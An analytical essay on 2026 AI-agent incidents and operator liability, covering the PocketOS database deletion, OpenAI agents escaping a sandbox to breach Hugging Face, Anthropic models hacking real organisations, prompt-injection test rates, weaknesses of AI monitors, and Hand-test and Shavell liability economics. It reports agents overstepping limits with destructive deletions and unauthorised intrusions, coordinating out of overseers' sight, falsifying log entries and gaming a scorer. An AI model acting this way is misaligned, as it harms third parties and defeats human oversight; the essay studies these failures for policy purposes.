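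PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and Cursor's own instructions also forbade destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane and many headlines called this a confession. The explanation is decent evidence that the rules were part of the model's input, but much weaker evidence of why the deletion happened, since the model wrote it afterwards. Even the reasoning that a model writes while working may not fully show what it is doing internally, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out.

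Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the missing data (also reported in Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*). Railway explained that it keeps separate disaster backups off site (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Crane's customers still had a terrible weekend, but the permanent loss was far smaller than he feared when he wrote his post.

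Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have used a token with less access. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments, so every token gave full access. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project, but admits that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Either way, Crane didn't know how much access the token he had stored on the machine gave.

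| What made the loss possible | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|
| The agent could read a file containing a powerful token | PocketOS |
| PocketOS had no recent copy of its data outside the deleted volume that it could restore itself | PocketOS |
| The token gave access to the whole account | PocketOS, by choosing another if one existed; Railway, by making the choice clear |
| The agent could send a destructive command without anyone's approval | PocketOS and Cursor |
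| Railway deleted the volume and its listed backups immediately | Railway |
| The model responded to a credential problem with a deletion that nobody had requested | Anthropic |

PocketOS could have prevented the loss without any help from Anthropic. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known its powers. That is a reasonable excuse for storing the token but a poorer one for losing the backups, because Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, as Crane points out. The documentation also warned about deletions through Railway's programming interface, which the agent used. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee quoted the warning in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread, and explained that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through Railway's website.

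Railway could also have prevented most of the damage, and for all its customers at once. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface could now also be undone for 48 hours. Anthropic could have made the deletion less likely by training the model differently, but probably couldn't have ruled it out. Crane concluded that written instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the real barriers have to be in the systems the agent uses.

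The case supports the claim that operators can usually prevent this kind of harm, since PocketOS had several ways to do so. It gives less reason to think they will. PocketOS already had a strong reason to protect the data, because its customers couldn't run their businesses without it, but it didn't know what the token could do. Liability to those customers might have given PocketOS another reason to find out, though the company still wouldn't have known where to look.

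### How often models fail

Developers' tests are better evidence than a single accident of how often models break their instructions, although the results depend heavily on the situation. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. This is a big improvement, but OpenAI knew about this failure and had every reason to fix it, so the result is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet. Secure AI Now reports that 16 percent of agents' successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating, which is a reason for particular caution about difficult work.

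Prompt injection has also become much less successful against the best models. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5, 20.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol, and 43.9 percent against Luna, a smaller version of GPT-5.6. Schneier (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Schneier, a security expert, thinks that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

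The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites an even better result from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The true rate could still be above zero, since an agent that failed in 1 percent of such scenarios would have about a one-in-four chance of passing all 129. Real attackers also learn from failed attempts and try again.

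Tests of Opus 4.6, the older model in the PocketOS accident, show how much the setting and the number of attempts matter. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on the model failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1 percent. OpenAI found a similar difference between settings for GPT-5.6. Attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The wholesaler's agent is exposed to attacks through outside content because it reads other people's emails.

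These differences between models give operators some indirect control over behaviour they can't train. The wholesaler can choose a model with a better record. Choosing Opus 5 over Sol based on the Gray Swan test would have cut the measured rate of successful attacks by nine-tenths. The wholesaler would still need limits at the bank, since even a low rate adds up over thousands of emails.

Developers mostly test one model in a simple, controlled situation, whereas a working agent deals with colleagues, strangers and sometimes other agents. Shapira and colleagues tested agents in conditions closer to real work. They gave six agents email accounts, long-term memory and their own virtual machines, and connected them to Discord, a chat service. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make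 them misbehave.

The researchers describe eleven cases in which things went wrong. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices to one another. One had no tool for deleting a confidential email, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the information was gone. Agents also resisted some attacks, for example by refusing to help fake the sender of an email. The researchers were looking for failures and needed only one example of each, so their cases don't show how common such failures are.

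They had also let the agents run any command, use their tools without restriction and rewrite their own instructions. A careful company would not set up an invoice agent that way, and tighter permissions would probably have prevented the worst damage. But permissions would do less to stop an agent from obeying the wrong person, because its job may include giving a customer's address to someone entitled to it. The operator can require proof of identity before the agent releases anything, and Shapira and colleagues warn against treating a displayed name as proof.

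The agents rarely took the initiative and usually went back to their owners for detailed instructions, even when the owners had told them to act on their own. The researchers partly blamed faulty scheduling software. Whatever the cause, the study is not evidence that agents with this much freedom inevitably start projects of their own.

### Why supervision weakens

Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that agents can complete tasks that would take human experts days. In METR's published version, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have seen AI systems do. According to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, he warned that agents often act too fast and in too great a volume for people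 to supervise them in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

One supervisor may be unable to check everything an agent does. Suppose an agent takes ten actions a minute and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to check each one. In an eight-hour day the agent takes 4,800 actions and the supervisor checks 960 of them, or a fifth. If the company runs a hundred agents, the same supervisor checks one action in 500. Longer tasks make each check harder, since the 400th step may make sense only to someone who remembers what happened at the 12th. An agent can also act too fast for a supervisor to stop it, even one who is watching the right screen, as the nine seconds in the PocketOS case suggest.

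Other AI systems can read fast enough to keep up, but they have their own weaknesses. A monitor may share the blind spots of the model it is watching, especially if both come from the same developer, and a prompt injection that fools the agent may fool the monitor too. Many monitors look for trouble in the reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra resists prompt injection better than Sol and takes fewer potentially destructive actions, but that its written reasoning is harder to monitor. An operator could therefore get an agent that behaves better but whose remaining failures are harder to notice. Reviewing the records afterwards can be just as laborious. Axios reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much data that they relied heavily on AI agents to digest it.

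Agents that work with other companies' agents are harder still to supervise. *Agent Security RFI*, a paper on the security of AI agents, explains that networks of these agents may span several operators and include agents outside the user's control. If the wholesaler's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, each company can see and stop only its own half of the exchange.

Painter's point is about agents working at a particular speed and scale, and operators choose both, so it doesn't show that operators have lost control. The wholesaler can run one agent instead of a hundred, or make it pause before each payment. Companies have so far been reluctant to do this. Secure AI Now reports that METR knew of no AI company that imposed strict requirements for human oversight of its own agents, even though those agents often had permissions comparable to an employee's. But supervision cancels much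 of the benefit of using agents. If someone has to check every invoice, the wholesaler may as well have that person process them. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how likely and how large the harm is.

### What undecidability proves

Some people argue that controlling advanced AI is mathematically impossible. They usually rely on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. It states that no procedure can correctly determine, in finite time for every possible program, whether the program has that property. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable.

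*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, uses this kind of reasoning to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent system that could run any program. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any program would harm people. For any program, one could build a new program that runs the original in a harmless simulation and then, if the simulation finishes, harms people. The new program harms people only if the original finishes, so the checker would reveal whether any program eventually finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so the perfect checker can't exist.

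The proof is sound, but it applies to a checker that must work for every possible program, and an operator needs to control only one system. Particular programs are often easy to judge. A program that prints "hello" and stops is clearly harmless, and engineers have mathematically proved properties of far more complicated software, including the core of an operating system. Rice's theorem also applies to accounting programs, which companies manage to control well enough. A checker can get around the theorem by rejecting every program it can't verify as safe, though it will also reject many safe ones.

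An operator can prevent some of an agent's actions without predicting everything it will do. A bank that refuses payments above £5,000 doesn't need to know whether the model will attempt one.

The theorem doesn't rule out control, but that doesn't prove control is possible. Real computers have finite memory, which in principle makes many undecidable questions decidable, but checking every state of a large model would take far longer than anyone could wait. Nobody has proved that a large language model will behave safely in an office, or even defined mathematically what that would mean. The bank can enforce a limit because "more than £5,000" is easy to define, but a rule that blocks every misleading email and lets the honest ones through is much harder to write.

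## Whether the AI agents in the 2026 incidents did what they were told

When asked about an Australian government health portal, Ferguson claimed that agents merely carried out instructions. Bolt recounts that Ferguson brought up a meme in which a man tells his computer to hack a website and is astonished when it does. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed accounts of several incidents, and outside investigators had gone through more than a thousand logs from the worst one, so his claim can be checked against a good deal of evidence.

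An agent's harmful act can relate to its instructions in different ways. If the wholesaler's bookkeeper tells the invoice agent to break into a supplier's portal and it does, that is *ordered harm*, which is what the meme describes. If she tells it to clear the backlog and it breaks into the portal to find an order number, it has pursued the assigned goal by *unauthorised means*. If it reports the supplier to the tax office for fraud while processing the invoices, it has acted with *no relevant instruction*.

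A company can prevent the harm an agent would do on its orders by not giving those orders. To stop an agent from doing its job by unauthorised means, the company has to foresee the shortcuts the agent might take, or set permissions that block the ones it didn't foresee. Acts unrelated to the agent's instructions are even harder to prepare for, because the company can't tell from the job what to guard against.

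### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator. Each agent had to break into a practice target and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI switched off safeguards that it uses for customers. It relied on a sandbox, an environment closed off from the internet, to keep the agents away from real systems.

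Ferguson is right that people told these agents to hack, but the agents hacked something other than what they were told to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail the test. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the models wrote as they worked.

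OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents frequently said the behaviour was unintended, and found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the job. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, reasoning that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Hardly any agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

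Many of the tasks really were impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without using the specified flaw. But they assumed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They looked for ways to trick the scorer, and their search for information about it led them to Hugging Face, which hosts data from similar tests. The attack was unnecessary even for cheating, because OpenAI had no such check and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

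OpenAI puts more weight on a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for the answers online. The two accounts overlap. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it tagged 97 with an interest in the scorer and 89 with an interest in solutions or other agents' records. They didn't have time to check the tags carefully, but on either account the agents used unauthorised means. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Arguably the agents weren't even pursuing the assigned goal, because OpenAI wanted to find out whether its models could exploit certain flaws, and a faked pass wouldn't have shown whether they could.

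The logs contain plenty of instructions to attack Hugging Face, but other agents wrote them. Some agents acted as coordinators and handed out assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinator. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, and one of its researchers suggested that this might explain why they took up requests from unfamiliar agents on the board. It would be an exaggeration to say that OpenAI had given the instructions to attack.

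OpenAI's training was also partly to blame for the break-out. In one exercise, an agent had to set a particular timestamp on a post on a practice social media site, but the site had no control for this. The agent took over administrator powers on its machine, changed the time and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. As the developer, OpenAI would be responsible for these habits even if somebody else had been running the agents. Ferguson compared an agent to a hammer and said that the man who wields it should suffer the consequences, but the comparison doesn't account for habits that an agent learns in training.

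### The warnings before the breach

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. The company's technical report gives the dates. The "package store" in the table is an internal service that agents could install software from.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
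|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent without internet access tries to break out in order to finish a spreadsheet |
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving one another notes in the package store |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store; around this time, a team at OpenAI notices an agent using the notes and disallowed internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator powers over the store; an alert leads staff to the test, and they advise that it need not stop |
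| 4–5 July | Agents overload the store, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents find another way to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on the last day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were involved |

OpenAI took nine days from the first intrusion to connect it to its own test. On 17 July, before making that connection, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

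The alert on 27 June was the best chance to prevent what followed. The staff on call had worked out that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, but let the run continue. OpenAI says the significance of the messages was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response, and admits that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

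Several precautions were missing. The agents shared one service and, until July, one set of credentials for it, which made it easy for them to find each other. OpenAI also had no effective system for reading the agents' reasoning and alerting someone during the test. OpenAI says the protections it gives customers would have helped a great deal. In preliminary experiments, running the models with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product cut their tendency to compromise outside systems more than 100-fold. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in every run OpenAI tried it on.

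OpenAI ran these experiments after the fact, on an attack it already understood, so the results probably overstate how well the safeguards work. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the protections that stop a model from hacking, since it wanted to measure how well the model could hack. But that didn't justify running the test without a monitor that only tells staff what the agents are doing.

### How far to trust the logs

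Ferguson's argument depends on audit trails, and some of the agents tampered with theirs. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7 percent of the transcripts they studied contained falsified entries, which showed one command while the machine ran another. The falsifications they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in the transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied, unless the graders and monitors use a different record. Even so, the tampering is unlikely to have hidden who ordered the attack. The agents' reasoning about the tampering was nearly always about fooling the automated scorer, and there was little sign that they tried to deceive people. They also did not alter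 their own reasoning, where they wrote about the tampering quite openly.

The independent investigation had other weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they worry that this made their account too charitable. OpenAI also limited the questions they could investigate and could redact what they published, although they say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

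OpenAI has some interest in showing that nobody ordered the attack, but the evidence for this comes from reasoning that the agents wrote at the time, across hundreds of runs, and it fits the record of their actions. Ferguson's description is therefore wrong for the incident that started the September debate, because the agents' instructions ruled out what they did.

### Anthropic's three breached organisations

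Ferguson's description fits the Anthropic cases better. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, a Claude model got into an outside organisation's real systems. Four of the six hit the same organisation, so there were three victims.

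Anthropic and Irregular, a contractor that supplied the test environments, shared the role of operator. The prompt told Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag, and set no limits on where Claude could look. It also said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

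For much of each run, Claude did what it was asked to do but had been given the wrong target, and the fault for that lies with whoever specified the target. This excuse becomes weaker once there are signs that real people could be harmed, and the models differed in how they responded to such signs.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website happened to share a name with the fictional company in its exercise. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually identified the company as real in its reasoning, but that never led it to stop. In two runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

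Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software registry. The code stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early on, the model had written in its reasoning that such an upload on the real internet was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the date on the machines was 2026.

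An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company had no connection to the test. Anthropic sees a hopeful pattern because the newest model behaved best, but warns that three unrelated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

These cases fall between ordered harm and unauthorised means. Anthropic told Claude to break into a target, and Claude broke into the wrong one because Anthropic had given it false information. The four Opus 4.7 runs moved closer to unauthorised means when the model identified the target as real and continued anyway. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. That view is reasonable for the research model but less convincing for Opus 4.7. It protects the reputation of Anthropic's product but would help the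 company little in a negligence case, because it means the company's own precautions were at fault.

Those precautions would have taken little effort. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet before the tests began, watching the logs as they came in, and reading more of the transcripts afterwards. It also thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

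The first of the three incidents took place in April, but Anthropic didn't find it for about three months because it hadn't looked. It began looking on 23 July and found all three the next day. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Without Anthropic's voluntary review, they might never have learned of the break-ins, and they couldn't have sued without knowing about them.

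### Incidents with a thinner record

Several other incidents are harder to classify because the answer depends on exactly what the agent was asked to do. For example, OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its agents had hacked a portal of Medicare, the country's public health-insurance scheme. If the prompt was anything like "find Australian medicine statistics", the example in the title of Crooked Timber's article, the agent clearly used unauthorised means, because people who ask for statistics don't normally want anyone to hack a health service. Ferguson's meme would apply only if the prompt asked for the hack.

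Dickinson Wright mentions reports of attempted break-ins at the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and of more than 16,500 scans aimed at the United Nations. In May, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced the software registry RubyGems to suspend new sign-ups. Independent researchers later attributed it to a swarm of OpenAI agents, citing packages with "oai" in their names and code that looked machine-written. OpenAI said it was investigating. The names are weak evidence because anyone can put "oai" in a package name, so investigators first need to establish whose agents they were.

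In October Anthropic, again the operator, disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The tip is the best candidate for an act with no relevant instruction, like the invoice agent's report to the tax office. But if the test had invited the models to report suspected crimes, they were doing an assigned job badly. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded quickly to the disclosure. Stanciuc reports that it told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification".

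In most of these cases, the developer was running its own models. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests companies' models, also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, and Irregular, a contractor, ran the tests in cases involving Anthropic, Google and Meta. Both facts are evidence against blaming the whole problem on the habits of one or two companies, although a contractor working for several developers could repeat the same mistake at each.

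### Measuring how often agents leave their scope

A list of incidents can't show how often agents go out of scope, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing happened. Controlled tests can measure this, at least for the situations they cover. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra kept to its authorised target far better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The AI Security Institute ranked the two models in the opposite order. It tested a pre-release version of Astra in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they depend on, in 29.2 percent of runs. Nobody had requested the attack, and the targets were out of scope. Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

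Part of the explanation may be that the Institute counted completed attacks. Completing an attack takes skill as well as bad behaviour, and Astra is the more capable model. If Sol attempted as many attacks but failed at most of them, its lower score would be weak evidence of restraint. The comparison is still worrying, because people whose systems are under attack have reason to care about the attacks that succeed. OpenAI's test also measured a failure that the company already knew to look for.

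The 29.2 percent figure does not predict how the public version of Astra would behave, because that version runs with classifiers on. The simulated setting could also have skewed the figure in either direction. Mythos 5 went ahead with its upload after concluding that its environment was simulated, and a model that reached the same conclusion in the Institute's test might attack more readily than it would on the open internet. A model that recognized the situation as a safety test might instead behave better than usual.

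OpenAI had similar trouble with its next model. In late September it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The decision is good evidence for Sacks and Huang's claim about control, that a company can always decline to launch. It is also evidence that a leading developer, two months after its most embarrassing incident, still couldn't control its newest model well enough to release it. Holding back a release protects only against what customers' agents might do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, and most of them used a model that the company never intended to release.

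### Careless operators or unmanageable agents

Some people conclude from these incidents that the operators were careless. Bernard Montel, an executive at the security company Tenable, argues in TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’* (2026) that the word "rogue" gives companies a scapegoat for poor engineering. In his view, an agent that behaves unpredictably is almost always doing what it was optimised to do, through a shortcut its developers didn't anticipate. He wants companies to rely on strict permissions and isolation, and to be strictly liable when they don't. His employer sells security products, but the record supports his main point. In both incidents with a detailed public record, an ordinary precaution was missing, and OpenAI's staff had a warning two weeks before the break-in.

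Montel's description still differs from Ferguson's. A model optimised for high scores may do things its instructions forbid, as happened at Hugging Face. If developers keep failing to anticipate the shortcuts models take, telling operators to be careful will have limited effect.

The opposite reading is that these were about the best operators anyone could hope for. OpenAI had built the models, could read their reasoning, owned the computers they ran on, employed security specialists, and could have stopped the test at any moment. On 5 and 6 July, its staff found the compromised package store, took it offline and blocked the routes the agents had used. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw. If OpenAI couldn't keep agents in a sandbox under those conditions, a hospital or a wholesaler seems unlikely to manage it.

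Both readings are partly right, because they are about different kinds of control. OpenAI's repairs failed against agents that were good at finding new flaws, which is evidence that steering such agents is very difficult. But neither company was helpless. OpenAI could have kept the tests off until it understood what the agents had been doing since May, or run them without the package store, which it removed from that environment after the breach. When it let the run continue on 27 June, it misjudged how much the alert mattered. Getting that decision right required no advance in computer science, and Anthropic's mistake was simpler still.

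The test conditions limit how far the findings apply to ordinary use. OpenAI had switched off safeguards, told the agents to hack, given many of them impossible tasks, and launched tens of thousands at once, some with budgets large enough to run for days. The main model's training had encouraged persistence, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. Hardly any of these conditions would apply to a wholesaler using a commercial model to process invoices.

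The warnings from May are more relevant to the wholesaler. The agent that tried to break out on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet and couldn't open the links it needed. Four days later, another agent began leaving notes because it lacked a file of protein data. Both were doing routine work, not hacking tasks, and got stuck because they lacked a piece of information, much as the invoice agent does when an order number is missing. Both incidents happened during training, so a finished model may behave better, but the PocketOS agent was a commercial product doing a routine job when it deleted the database.

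It is also hard to tell from these incidents how much an operator could achieve alone, because OpenAI and Anthropic were running models they had trained themselves. OpenAI could have given each agent separate credentials and stopped the test in June as the operator, but it could also have stopped rewarding agents for getting around obstacles because it was the developer. A hospital that rents the same model has only the operator's options.

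## How the threat of liability makes an operator careful

A hospital or wholesaler that rents a model can still narrow the agent's permissions, have somebody approve its riskier steps, or run fewer agents. These precautions all take time or money, and the harm they prevent may be harm to somebody else. Liability is supposed to give the operator a reason to take them by making it pay for that harm.

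### From expected damages to precautions

Suppose an American freight company runs an agent that can write to a booking database it shares with other firms. The agent has a 2 percent chance each year of corrupting the database and costing those firms $1 million. The expected loss is 2 percent of $1 million, or $20,000 a year. For $12,000 a year, the company could have an employee approve every bulk change. This would cut the chance to 0.5 percent and the expected loss to $5,000, a saving of $15,000.

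If the company doesn't have to pay for the damage, the approval step costs it $12,000 and saves it nothing, so a company that cares only about profit won't adopt it. If the company does have to pay, it can expect to lose $20,000 a year without the step and $17,000 with it, including the employee's time. It will adopt the step even if nobody there cares about the other firms, and no official has to tell it which precaution to take.

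Shavell's (2005) survey of the economics, *Liability for Accidents*, gives the general version. A party that must pay for all the harm it causes will choose the spending on care, *x*, that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care and *h* is the harm. Leaving aside lawyers and courts, that sum is also the total cost to everyone, so the party's selfish choice is the best one for society.

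The result depends on the numbers. In the table, the freight company pays for any harm whether or not it was careless.

| Change to the example | Yearly cost of approval | Yearly fall in damages the company expects to pay | Does it adopt the step? | Would the step be worthwhile for everyone together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12,000 | $15,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Approval costs more | $18,000 | $15,000 | No | No |
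| The loss would be only $600,000 | $12,000 | $9,000 | No | No |
| The approver reads carelessly, so the chance falls only to 1 percent | $12,000 | $10,000 | No | No |
| The company has to pay only half the time | $12,000 | $7,500 | No | Yes |
| The company thinks the risks are half their true size | $12,000 | $7,500 | No | Yes |

When approval costs $18,000, the company is right to skip it, and a law requiring it would waste money. Liability fails when the company expects to escape payment or misjudges the risk, as PocketOS did with its token. With the original numbers, the company adopts approval only if it expects to be made to pay for the harm more than 80 percent of the time. An operator also has less incentive to be careful if it is judgment-proof, meaning that damages awarded against it can't be collected.

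A judge made a similar calculation before economists took up the subject. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) had to decide whether a barge owner was partly to blame for the loss of its own barge. The barge broke loose from a New York pier in January 1944, hit a tanker's propeller and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The owner's attendant had left 21 hours before the barge broke loose and had no excuse for his absence.

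Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under what lawyers now call the Hand test, an owner who skips a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He decided it was fair to expect an attendant aboard during working hours in daylight, and left the owner to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

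Taken literally, the formula compares the cost of a precaution with the whole expected loss, which is right only if the precaution removes the risk entirely. An $18,000 approval step would pass that test because the expected loss is $20,000, even though the step would reduce that loss by only $15,000. The marginal form of the test avoids this mistake. It compares the extra cost of a precaution with the resulting reduction in expected loss, as Feldman and Kim (2005) explain in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*. It also shows when to stop adding precautions. Once the freight company has its approval step, only $5,000 of expected loss remains, so a second reviewer at $6,000 a year can't be worthwhile.

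Either form is difficult to apply to an AI agent because nobody knows P very well. OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute could not even agree on which of two models was more likely to go out of scope. But a court doesn't always need a precise figure. After the June alert at OpenAI, for example, pausing the test would have been a small burden compared with almost any plausible estimate of the danger. The legal test is much less helpful for an operator that has taken the obvious precautions and has to decide whether to take one more.

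### Why strict liability can mean fewer agents

If the agent corrupts the database despite the approval step, the freight company pays under strict liability but not under negligence. The two rules can still produce the same amount of care. Shavell shows that if courts set the standard of care correctly, a company will meet it under negligence to avoid paying damages, and will choose the same precautions under strict liability because they reduce its expected damages by more than they cost.

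A negligence rule can give the company a stronger incentive than strict liability. If the company adopts the step, it escapes liability, so it saves all $20,000 in expected damages rather than $15,000. It would adopt the step if it expected to pay more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent under strict liability. This assumes that a court would make a careless company pay even for accidents that an approver would have missed. If the victims had to prove that approval would have prevented the accident, negligence would lose this advantage.

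But under strict liability, a court needs to establish only that the agent caused the harm and how large the harm was, while under negligence it also has to work out how much care was appropriate and how much the company took. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which matters for safety but which a court can hardly ever establish. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be how closely the approver reads each request. A court can see from the logs that somebody clicked "yes", but it may not be able to tell whether that person was paying attention. A negligence rule therefore gives the company little reason to spend money on making approvers more attentive, since neither the company nor the victim can prove how attentive they were.

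The rules also differ in how they affect the amount of an activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, pointed out that under negligence, drivers who take due care owe nothing for accidents, so they have no legal reason to consider whether a trip is worth the risk to pedestrians. Even careful driving adds some risk with every mile, so people drive too much. Under strict liability, drivers pay for the accidents that care doesn't prevent, so they skip trips that aren't worth the risk.

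The same applies to the number of agents. Suppose each agent the freight company runs needs its own $12,000 approval step and still causes $5,000 of expected harm to other firms. The first agent would bring in $40,000 a year, the second $25,000, the third $15,000, and the fourth $8,000. Under negligence, the company counts only the $12,000, so it runs three agents. Under strict liability, it counts the full $17,000, so it runs two. The third agent brings in $15,000 but costs $17,000 once the other firms' losses are included.

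In Shavell's notation, *z* is the number of agents and *b*(*z*) is their total benefit. The best number maximises *b*(*z*) − *z*[*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*], so a company should add agents until the benefit of one more equals *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under a negligence rule, it adds them until that benefit equals *x* alone. The difference, *p*(*x*)*h*, is the expected harm that remains after reasonable care, so a negligence rule works well for agents that are nearly safe when supervised and badly for agents that stay dangerous.

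Competition leads operators to pass this cost on to customers. In Shavell's example, careful taxi drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit, so fares leave out the cost of those accidents and people take too many taxis. Similarly, a company that sells invoice processing by AI agent would charge too little if suppliers bore the damage from mistakes its agents made despite the company's care, and it would win business from safer methods.

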